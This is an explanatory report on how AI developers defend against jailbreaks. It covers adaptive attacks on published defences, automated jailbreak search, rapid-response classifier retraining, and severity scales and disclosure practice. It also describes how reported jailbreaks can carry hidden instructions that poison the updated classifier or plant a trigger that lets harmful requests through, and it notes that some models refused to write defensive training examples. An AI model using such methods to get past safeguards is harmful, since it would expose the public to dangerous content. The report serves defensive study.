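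Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks of the kinds that beat the older system. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who wants reliable instructions therefore has to keep searching after the first success, and the hours reported in these tests include only part of that extra work. Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that degrade answers less, and the cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol apparently degraded them very little.

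### Why published defences looked stronger than they were

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that deploy safeguards themselves.

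Some of the defences added protective instructions to the prompt, and others trained the model on examples of attacks, put a filter around it, or hid a test that an attack was supposed to disturb. Two defences based on instructions let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. A defence based on training let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

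The earlier tests mostly reused public attacks. A defence can learn to recognise those without getting much better at recognising others, particularly if its designers used similar examples to build it. Other tests used automated attacks but gave them little computing power and didn't adjust them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted after each failure. When they gave one attack a full description of the defence, the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

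A developer that tests a repair against one jailbreak can wrongly conclude that the repair stops others. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, it solved 10%, and after further repairs, none. OpenAI rightly limits the last figure to "this attack", since AISI found others.

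### Whether layers make the difference

Production systems have advantages that the 12 defences lacked. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence alone. Most of the filters they tested were small models, whereas Anthropic builds its second-stage classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model. Their program for attacking the filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer. Customers of a deployed system don't see that score, and OpenAI may restrict or ban the account of a user who keeps trying. Most of the 12 tests also involved *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, so the results apply only indirectly to jailbreaks.

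The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. A success rate of 95% could follow an hour's search or a week's, and the difference matters to a developer who repairs bypasses in three days.

Layered defences do seem to make an attacker work longer, which supports part of this reply. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk bypass in 198,000 queries, a far better result than any of the 12 defences achieved, even allowing for differences in counting. AISI's seven hours also came from one of the better-defended systems.

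The newest safeguards haven't kept skilled teams out. AISI has broken every system it tested, including layered ones, and outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded even against several filters combined. AISI's inside knowledge of GPT-5.6 Sol explains some of the speed with which it broke that system, but relying on attackers never learning how the safeguards work would be risky, since they can study the system for as long as it is on sale.

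OpenAI argues that a narrow jailbreak doesn't get a cyberattacker far, because the work takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Anthropic makes the same argument about biological weapons. The length of the work doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long task, and AISI found several of those. To stop an attacker who has one, the developer has to rely on noticing the activity and banning the account.

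### What automated search changes

Expert hours are becoming a less reliable measure of effort because programs now do part of the search for jailbreaks. A program tries a prompt, scores the result and uses the score to choose its next attempt. Nasr and colleagues found such programs effective but less dependable than people. On a selection of tasks that both attempted, the programs succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers 100%. The comparison favored the humans, because more than 500 people took part in the competition and only one of them had to succeed.

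In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation probably reduces the work of breaking a system again more than the work of breaking it the first time, because someone has to design the search but can then rerun it unattended after each repair. If so, each repair protects the system for less time than you would expect from the hours experts spent on the first break.

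It is harder to say how much cheaper a bypass has become. Counting only expert hours or only computing hours misses part of the cost, but a price in dollars, which the research organisation FAR.AI uses in its leaderboard, can include both. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard type of AI chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about a month. That was a thorough search by the defender, whereas an attacker can stop at the first bypass that works.

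Automated search usually needs many attempts, which developers can use to detect it. Anthropic's testers sent almost two queries a minute on average, a pace that would stand out on an ordinary customer's account. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but then has to create those accounts and keep the developer from linking them.

Developers can also run the same searches themselves. OpenAI says it will keep doing so while GPT-5.6 is in use, and it has trained a model called GPT-Red to discover new attacks, though so far GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection. A developer that finds a bypass before anyone else can fix it with no exposure window, but this depends on its search finding the same bypasses that attackers would. OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6 Sol missed universal jailbreaks that AISI found, despite the 700,000 hours of computing it used.

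## How can a safeguard be updated from a few examples of a new attack?

A tester who reports a new jailbreak may give the developer only one working prompt. Blocking that exact prompt does little, since an attacker can reword it. A classifier normally needs many varied examples to recognise the whole technique, and people keep using the jailbreak if the developer waits for those examples to appear in real traffic. Rapid response uses artificial examples instead. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method after some of the strongest published defences had been broken within hours of release. It proposed that developers focus on quickly noticing and blocking new jailbreaks instead of relying on one defence that never fails.

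The experiments date from November 2024 and use models that companies have since replaced. The figures show what the method could do in tests, and companies have now tried it on live systems.

### One report, a thousand variants

Suppose a tester sends in one prompt that gets a chatbot to explain identity theft by presenting the request as part of a film script. A developer following the method takes these steps:

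1. Staff or software confirm that the prompt produced a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise such an answer afterwards, but not quickly enough to stop it from reaching the user.
2. The developer gives the prompt to a language model, which summarises how the jailbreak works and then writes a new one of the same kind for a different harmful request. The model does this 1,000 times, covering many types of harm. This step is called *proliferation*.
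3. The developer combines the variants with an equal number of harmless requests from ordinary users and trains the classifier to tell the two apart.
4. The developer sets the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as it did before the update, and checks the result on ordinary traffic.
5. The new classifier replaces the old one.

In the experiment closest to this example, Peng and colleagues trained a single classifier on one reported jailbreak from each of several families. When they trained it only on copies of the reported prompts, 12% of later attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants of each prompt. These are averages over the families, so the rate for the film script alone could be higher or lower.

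### What the benchmark tests

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a set of tests, to compare ways of responding to new jailbreaks. It covers six families. In one, a program keeps refining a prompt until it works. The others hide the request inside another task, tell the model to change its rules, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, lead up to the request over several messages, or encode the text. The researchers ran each family on 100 harmful requests to get training examples and on 100 different requests for testing.

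They also ran an altered version of each family on another 100 requests. The altered encoding attack, for instance, uses a different code. The benchmark therefore measures both whether the updated system blocks the same jailbreak when the request inside it changes and whether it blocks a modified jailbreak it has never seen.

The altered versions are the "unseen" attacks in the paper's results, but they belong to families the classifier has been trained on. The benchmark doesn't test any completely new technique. It also fixes the alterations in advance, so it doesn't include adaptive attacks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks around it.

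The benchmark used GPT-4o from OpenAI and two small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier screened the requests to all three. The researchers measured false positives by counting how often each system refused requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Software had already removed inappropriate content from WildChat's requests, so few of them would be hard to tell from an attack.

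### Five ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues gave the reported jailbreaks and their variants to five different defences.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter rules | A language model writes text patterns that match known jailbreaks, and the system blocks any request that fits one | Very effective on the same jailbreak, much less so on altered versions |
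| Fine-tuned guard | The developer retrains the classifier on the examples | Most effective on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Embedding classifier | Software turns each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple classifier sorts the lists | Lost much of its effect on altered versions |
| Few-shot guard | The classifier stays the same but sees the five most similar known jailbreaks next to each request | Held up better on altered versions than the filter rules did |
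| Defensive prompt | A language model writes a reminder of the rules, which the system adds to the user's request | Sometimes did better on altered versions than on the originals |

With one example from each family, the fine-tuned guard, which was the best of the five defences, cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same jailbreaks and by 93.6% on altered versions. For every 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about four would still succeed if attackers reused the old jailbreak, and about 64 if they altered it.

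The filter rules are still useful in an emergency. After one example, they reduced success on the same jailbreaks more than 15-fold. A developer can add a rule without retraining and remove it if it blocks legitimate users. Anthropic lists this kind of filter among the extra layers it might add if jailbreaks became too common. A developer could use a filter to stop people copying a published prompt while it trains a classifier to catch modified versions.

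All five defences increased refusals on WildChat, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. They also caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat before it was fine-tuned, so some of its improvement may have come from seeing harmless requests from the same collection used in the test. Anthropic's classifier blocked noticeably more biology questions after a similar update. Those questions are a harder test than WildChat, and blocking them is closer to the kind of mistake that would bother a legitimate scientist.

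### How much the variants contribute

The drop from 12% to 1.3% comes from variety in the training data. When the researchers generated fewer variants, they repeated the examples they had to keep the training set the same size. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times teaches the classifier little about other forms the technique could take.

The other defences improved less. With the full set of variants, attacks succeeded about half as often against the filter rules and the embedding classifier. The defensive prompt initially worked better than the fine-tuned guard, but it barely improved as the number of variants increased, so it ended up less effective than the guard.

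The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell by about 40% from the weakest model to the strongest, though not steadily, and the other defences hardly benefited from stronger models. Some variants failed to reproduce the original jailbreak, but fine-tuning the guard on them still worked well, so a developer probably doesn't need to wait for perfect examples.

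Defenders can have trouble finding a model that will write the attack examples, because refusal training doesn't distinguish well between attackers and defenders. Researchers who repeated the method in 2026 found that GPT and Claude models refused the task, so they used Google's Gemini, which has adjustable safety filters.

### From the laboratory to live systems

Anthropic adopted rapid response in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It cites work by Peng and colleagues as an important reason it believes it can repair safeguards quickly.

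Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier classifier. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on those variants. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because people wrote the later attacks. But Anthropic had about 8,000 prompts to draw on, far more than a few examples. The people who wrote the later prompts were also attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to respond to the update.

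Anthropic expects repeated repairs to make its safeguards stronger over time, because training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against others. That seems reasonable for attacks that resemble each other, but less reasonable for attacks that exploit a safeguard's design, as some did with Anthropic's original pair of classifiers.

OpenAI uses a similar process against prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. An automated attacker that learns from its own successes and failures looks for new attacks. According to ITPro, OpenAI then retrains the browser's agent against the best of them, giving priority to those that currently work. In December 2025, OpenAI released an update after internal testing uncovered a new class of attack. Because OpenAI finds these examples itself, it can begin a repair before anyone outside the company has used the attack. However, OpenAI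 said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

### A repair in 16 hours

The most detailed account of rapid response on a commercial product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Sangfor sells a small, 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that screens requests and answers for other companies' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated the classifier since April 2026.

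At Sangfor, a round of updating takes about 16 hours. Staff spend the first two confirming the threat and preparing a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours, other software checks them in three, and training takes six hours on eight high-end chips. Some rounds need another eight hours of corrective training. When staff labelled the data by hand, each threat took them 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle three or four a month. In its first two months, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats.

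The 16 hours do not include the time Sangfor takes to collect examples or complete its release review. The process also requires 30 examples, so it is less suited to a bypass that someone has reported only once, although staff may write more examples themselves or take them from published research.

Sangfor's additions to the original method are mostly checks. Half of the generated examples are harmless. For a new disguise, the system applies the same disguise to harmless requests so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. For a new harmful subject, it writes legitimate questions about that subject, such as how to discourage gambling. A language model checks each label, and the system sends faulty examples back for rewriting.

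The system next runs the old classifier on the new examples and keeps every one it got wrong or was unsure about, along with some easy ones. When Ming and colleagues left out the easy examples, the updated classifier blocked 8.8% of harmless requests in the gambling test, compared with 1.5% when they kept some. Piet and colleagues similarly found in their weekly self-training experiments that retraining only on uncertain examples made a detector worse.

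The next table compares Sangfor's original classifier with the updated versions on two of the threats.

| New threat | Harmful requests caught: original | Harmful requests caught: updated | Harmless requests blocked: original | Harmless requests blocked: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Requests disguised as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

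The original classifier already caught nearly all the harmful role-play, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play. Almost all of the improvement from the update was therefore a drop in false positives. A quick update doesn't have to block more legitimate users, provided the developer also generates harmless examples that look like the attack.

A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, penalizes both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests. The updated classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published attacks that Sangfor had not used for training. This is some evidence that it learned the attack techniques and not just the habits of Sangfor's customers.

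The system failed to handle only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and staff took over after two failed attempts. Sangfor's classifier also reads only single requests or single exchanges, so the results don't cover jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. Some of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, and most of the tests use the company's own traffic. The paper's figures are good evidence that a company can run this process routinely, but weaker evidence that the updated classifier would stop a determined attacker.

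Testing such updates would require letting people attack the system while the developer repairs it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, points out that a fixed repair schedule can make this test unrealistic. If the developer repairs its classifier every 24 hours, a tester who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning can ask every test question before the repair arrives. A real attacker might use only a few answers that day, because the rest of the project takes time. The paper proposes running the repair every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. The developer sets that number to the most answers an attacker could use in a day, so the test's realism depends on how accurate that estimate is.

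### Feeding the update bad data

Rapid response trains a classifier on material written by attackers, so an attacker can write material designed to corrupt the updated classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this attack, a form of data poisoning, can work. The attacker submits a working jailbreak, which the developer accepts as a genuine report. The jailbreak contains hidden instructions for the language model that writes variants of it. That model then produces the text the attacker wants, and the developer adds it to the training set as examples of jailbreaks. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers and can't change the harmless examples or any of the labels.

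An attacker might do this to make the classifier block harmless requests. If it blocks enough of them, the developer has to either stop using it or raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more real attacks through. The attacker could also target a narrow set of requests, such as questions about one subject or any mention of a rival company, because the developer is less likely to notice those being blocked.

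The other aim is to create a hidden weakness. The poisoned classifier works normally until a request includes a certain topic or phrase, and then it treats the request as harmless. This would let an attacker get past the classifier again after the developer fixed the original jailbreak.

Huang and colleagues tested both on Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the classifier that Peng and colleagues used. Their training set contained 3,000 harmless requests and 3,000 variants generated from 900 reported jailbreaks. In most tests, they limited the attacker to about 1% of the training set, which took only 18 poisoned reports.

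When the attacker targeted a format, such as multiple-choice questions, the poisoned classifier blocked 90% to 100% of harmless exam questions in that format. A classifier updated on clean data blocked almost none. When the attacker targeted one of five academic subjects, the poisoned classifier blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on that subject and about 5% on others. Targeting the name ChatGPT made the classifier block at least 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 20% of those that mentioned Claude. It was harder to make the classifier block ordinary requests in general; in one set of tests, the attacker had to poison 5% of the data to get 39% to 50% of them blocked.

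The hidden weakness worked best on openly harmful requests. With one trigger, the classifier missed 96% of them. With another, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a classifier updated on clean data. The effect on jailbreaks varied more. The second trigger hid 55% of jailbreaks from a family the classifier had just been trained to catch, while the short form of a third trigger hid none of the encoded attacks. An earlier version of *Rapid Poison* claimed that both attacks reversed nearly all the targeted decisions, but the published results are more mixed.

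These are laboratory results. Gemini models wrote the variants, and the researchers prepared the reports themselves. The results don't show that anyone has poisoned a company's safeguards, or that Anthropic's internal checks would miss an attempt. But 18 reports is a small number, and with fewer genuine examples an attacker might need only one. When a developer updates a safeguard from a single report, whoever wrote that report has a great deal of influence over the update. In the original experiments by Peng and colleagues, each report supplied 1,000 of about 12,000 training examples. If a poisoned report corrupted all of its variants, they would make up about 8% of the training set, eight times the share in most of Huang and colleagues' tests.

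### What a developer can check

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model inspected each report before anyone generated variants from it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports, including 24.1% of the hardest kind, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At the average rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 reports to get 18 through, which is a real obstacle if each one must contain a working jailbreak. The second defence, cleaning the flagged reports, worked badly because the software often deleted everything or left traces of the hidden instructions. Discarding flagged reports would be safer, though it would lose a few genuine ones.

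For the second defence, they generated the variants with a model trained to ignore hidden instructions. In the one attack they tried, which targeted questions about law, the share of harmless questions blocked fell from 98% to zero. The result is promising, but the researchers used fixed, handwritten instructions. They expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better, and Nasr and colleagues' results on adaptive attacks support that. Huang and colleagues also mention using a model specialised in paraphrasing, which might be less susceptible to hidden instructions but would probably write poorer variants than a leading general model. This loss of quality may be tolerable, since in the 2024 tests only about 1.7 times as many attacks got past the fine-tuned guard with the weakest generator as with the strongest.

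Neither defence helps if corrupted examples reach the training set some other way. When Huang and colleagues skipped the generation step and added corrupted examples directly, the hidden weakness still appeared.

Sangfor's software checks the variants after the models have written them. In both of the attacks above, the corrupted variants are mostly harmless text with a harmful label, which is the kind of error the software looks for. Nobody has published a test of this check against deliberate poisoning, and an attacker might try to fool the checking model too. Sangfor also requires a person to confirm each threat before an update starts. Ming and colleagues say the company keeps this step because it makes the process harder to poison.

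Testing the finished classifier on harmless traffic would probably reveal a broad rise in false positives. It would reveal an attack on a single subject only if the test included enough questions about that subject, and it would almost certainly miss a hidden trigger, since ordinary requests seldom contain it. Checking that the classifier catches the reported jailbreaks wouldn't help, because the poisoned classifiers in the experiments had all passed such a test, with at least 90% accuracy on each family.

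A developer also needs to be able to undo an update. Sangfor trains each new version from the same starting model, so it can discard a bad version without carrying over what that version learned. It would still have to find and remove any poisoned examples, because each new training set includes the data kept from earlier rounds.

Huang and colleagues argue that a developer can't have fast adaptation, few false positives and resistance to poisoning all at once. Their experiments show a conflict but don't prove it is unavoidable, and checking may take less time than they suggest. At Sangfor, human confirmation and automated checks take about five of the 16 hours a repair takes. Skipping these steps would shorten the repair by less than a third and could let a poisoned update open a new bypass the developer doesn't know about.

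## How do reports of jailbreaks reach developers, and who decides how urgent a repair is?

Sangfor's 16 hours start once its staff have examples of the attack. If an outsider finds a jailbreak first, the example has to reach the people who can act on it. The finder submits a report, then the developer confirms that the jailbreak works, decides how serious it is, repairs the safeguard and may let the finder publish. Delays can arise at every stage, including before anyone at the company has read the prompt.

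In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the problems with disclosure are mostly not engineering ones: many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, the existing channels usually impose broad confidentiality, and developers rate the severity of their own flaws. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. They are well informed but not neutral, because they know the process from the side of the people who find jailbreaks.

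### Finding somewhere to send the report

The options in mid-2026 depended on the developer and on the type of harm.

| Developer | Type of jailbreak | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid bounty, by application | Confidential even after the repair, unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | Unpaid; the finder may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other developers |
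| OpenAI | Biological weapons | Paid bounty, by application or invitation | Confidential |
| Google | Any | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Any | Email address | None stated |

A *bounty* is a reward for reporting a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) later turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

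These terms suit someone who plans to look for a universal jailbreak, but they are awkward for someone who has already found one and must apply, wait for acceptance and sign a confidentiality agreement before submitting it. If acceptance takes two weeks and the repair takes three days, the developer can truthfully report a three-day fix even though the jailbreak stayed open for 17 days after its discovery.

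Outside bounty programs, someone who finds a jailbreak may have no safe way to report it. Testing a model for dangerous answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and the legal protection companies offer people who report ordinary security flaws may not extend to jailbreaks. Posting the prompt publicly would alert the developer but also give it to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often had to contact acquaintances inside the companies to get attention, which most researchers can't do.

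In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of the answers, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. We can't tell from one unanswered email how often xAI ignores reports, and the company may have fixed the flaw without telling him. But he couldn't find out whether it had, and he couldn't safely warn others publicly.

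Google defends its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its position is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools in its products. When they tried those tools, the feedback button let them label an answer unsafe but gave no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. The legal form carried a warning that Google might not act on it. Neither tool let them describe the method that had produced the answer.

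They also dispute Google's premise, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The rapid response experiments support this claim for techniques that resemble the reported one. Google's position fits other cases better, such as the attacks that led Anthropic to redesign its pair of classifiers. Even so, a slow repair is a poor reason to refuse reports, because a developer that expects a fix to take months has more reason to hear about the flaw early and can restrict access or monitor more closely in the meantime.

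Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages replies, since a record of a known flaw could help someone prove negligence later. Legal scholars have described this incentive since at least 2024. The explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it caused any particular company's silence, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

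### Confirming that the jailbreak works

A developer can't do much with a report of a problem it can't reproduce. In its bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Jailbreaks are harder to confirm than most software flaws because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kumari notes in *Explained* that a prompt that fails once may work when repeated. Staff may therefore need to run a prompt many times and record how often it succeeds before deciding whether the report is valid.

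Someone also has to judge whether the model's answers would work. A model can comply with a request for a weapon but give faulty instructions, and only a specialist may be able to tell. Sangfor allows two hours to confirm and describe a threat, but its staff mostly have to recognise a type of attack. A report about biological weapons could take much longer to assess if the developer has to find a biologist with the right background and permission to read the material.

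Many reports may describe the same weakness. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If a different person reported each combination, staff would have to work out which ones a single repair could cover. An open channel would bring in more of these duplicates, which is a drawback of the year-round reporting that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

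### Who decides how serious it is

Developers normally decide for themselves how urgent a repair is. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and the company has sole discretion over the award. How soon to repair the flaw is a separate decision. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set the repair schedule alone and don't guarantee that they will act.

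Developers have a motive to understate how serious a flaw is, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading developers' safety practices, found that their published safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and don't make clear who inside the company has the final say. For risk assessment, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

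But outsiders can't simply take over the grading, because only the developer can search its logs for other people using the technique and knows whether another layer would have caught the misuse. As a compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and that an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and developers would publish how often the expert was overruled.

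### Confidentiality and its costs

Participants in bounty programmes accept restrictions that go well beyond a delay before publication. Anthropic's terms prohibit them from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even if the company has already fixed it. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The main reason for confidentiality is strong, since attackers can immediately use a jailbreak that is published before the developer fixes it. There is also a case for keeping some details secret after the fix, because an attacker may be able to reword a blocked prompt, and any weapon instructions the jailbreak produced are still dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this, since they would let the agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers.

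They object to the permanent ban on saying anything else. If a developer disclosed that someone reported a serious jailbreak in March and that it fixed the flaw in May, attackers would gain very little, but customers and governments would learn how quickly the company responds. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for these dates than for the prompts.

The agreements may also delay repairs at other companies. If a jailbreak works on models from three developers, the finder who reports it to one may not be free to warn the other two. The leading companies have a partial remedy through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks among the flaws that member firms can share with one another. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Developers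 outside the Forum don't receive this information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement, because a sharing agreement shortens exposure windows only if the first developer passes the report on promptly.

Broad confidentiality terms can also reduce the number of reports. Some skilled testers have said publicly that the terms deter them, and others post their jailbreaks online instead. Anthropic has warned that, without a legitimate and well-paid channel, a finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Nobody has counted how many reports developers lose this way, but each lost report extends the time a jailbreak can be used before the developer learns of it.

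### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would hand much of the process to an independent organisation. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation checks the identity of finders and accepts their reports all year.
2. Its staff grade each jailbreak against a standard rubric, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keeps the details secret for a limited period while the developers make repairs.
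4. After that period, it helps the finder to publish, pays a reward funded by the developers, and releases statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's repairs take.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of software security flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories once the repairs are available. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool gives people who find flaws a place to report them, but it can't make developers respond.

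Step 3 would save the most time, since one report would reach several developers at once. Step 2 could lose some of that time if the organisation graded reports before notifying anyone, because a specialist's backlog would delay repairs that a developer could have begun the same day. The organisation could avoid this by forwarding plausible reports immediately and grading them afterwards. It would also need security at least as good as the developers' own, because a central store of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves.

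### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had begun working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so developers cannot use them to rank a jailbreak for biological weapons.

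| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak adds for an attacker | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How wide a range of tasks it unlocks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily someone who knows it can use it | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Scoring | The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 to 4 | Each component gets 0 to 3, and capability gain limits the overall rating |
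| Status | Early draft | Open for comments until 21 December 2026 |

Anthropic's scale runs from informational, the lowest level, through low to critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, the assessor can raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if it becomes much worse when combined with other unrepaired flaws. SecurityBrief UK describes three broad cases for discoverability: the technique is already public, a tester could find it with standard effort, or finding it takes specialist work and the finder reports it confidentially.

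The Forum's framework gives more weight to what an attacker gains. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. A jailbreak that adds little to existing tools therefore can't receive a high rating just because it is easy to find and use.

Suppose someone posts a short prompt that gets a model to find serious flaws in many kinds of software, including flaws that no other tool can find. The prompt takes no special skill to use. A year later, the jailbreak still works, but free tools can find the same flaws.

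| | When the prompt appears | When free tools catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic: other three axes | Full marks | Scoring has already stopped |
| Anthropic: overall level | 4 (critical) | 0 (informational) |
| Forum: capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Forum: other three components | 3 each | 3 each |
| Forum: overall rating | Highest | Lowest |

The rating in this example falls even though nobody has repaired anything, because both scales compare the jailbreak with the other tools an attacker could use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

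The two scales differ more when other tools have only partly caught up. If Anthropic's capability gain score falls from 4 to 1, the total drops by three points, but the other three scores can still keep the level up. The Forum's ceiling would lower the rating further. Lowering the rating this way makes sense for deciding which repair will prevent the most harm, but it also means a developer's most urgent repairs can become less urgent because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards.

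Anthropic's treatment of discoverability seems less convincing. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero on that axis, although a malicious user may have found it independently. The developer can check its logs for signs of this but may not recognise them. If it delays a repair because of the low score, it is assuming that nobody else has found the technique.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, describes a scale that counts the companies and models a jailbreak affects, which the other scales leave out. It also measures the range of subjects the jailbreak unlocks and the quality of the answers. In its worked example, a jailbreak works on three of five companies' systems, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%. The weighted score is 6.95 out of 10. A coordinator could use the first two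 counts to decide how many developers to warn. But the formula has no term for what other tools can do, so the score wouldn't fall in the earlier example.

### A severity score is not a deadline

Anthropic's draft sets no repair time for any level. Kumari describes the Forum's framework as a way to rank jailbreaks and prioritise fixes, and neither she nor Ferreira mentions a deadline in it. A developer could rate a jailbreak critical, put it at the top of the list and still take any amount of time to fix it.

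Software companies have dealt with this gap by using several systems together. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares jailbreak scoring with three of them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates how severe a flaw is. A second system estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and a third helps an organisation decide whether to act now or later. The jailbreak scales mostly rate severity. They include some clues about likely use, such as how easily others can find the technique, but the developer still decides when to make the repair.

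### What the law requires, and by when

Laws on advanced AI do contain deadlines, but these are for reporting incidents to the authorities.

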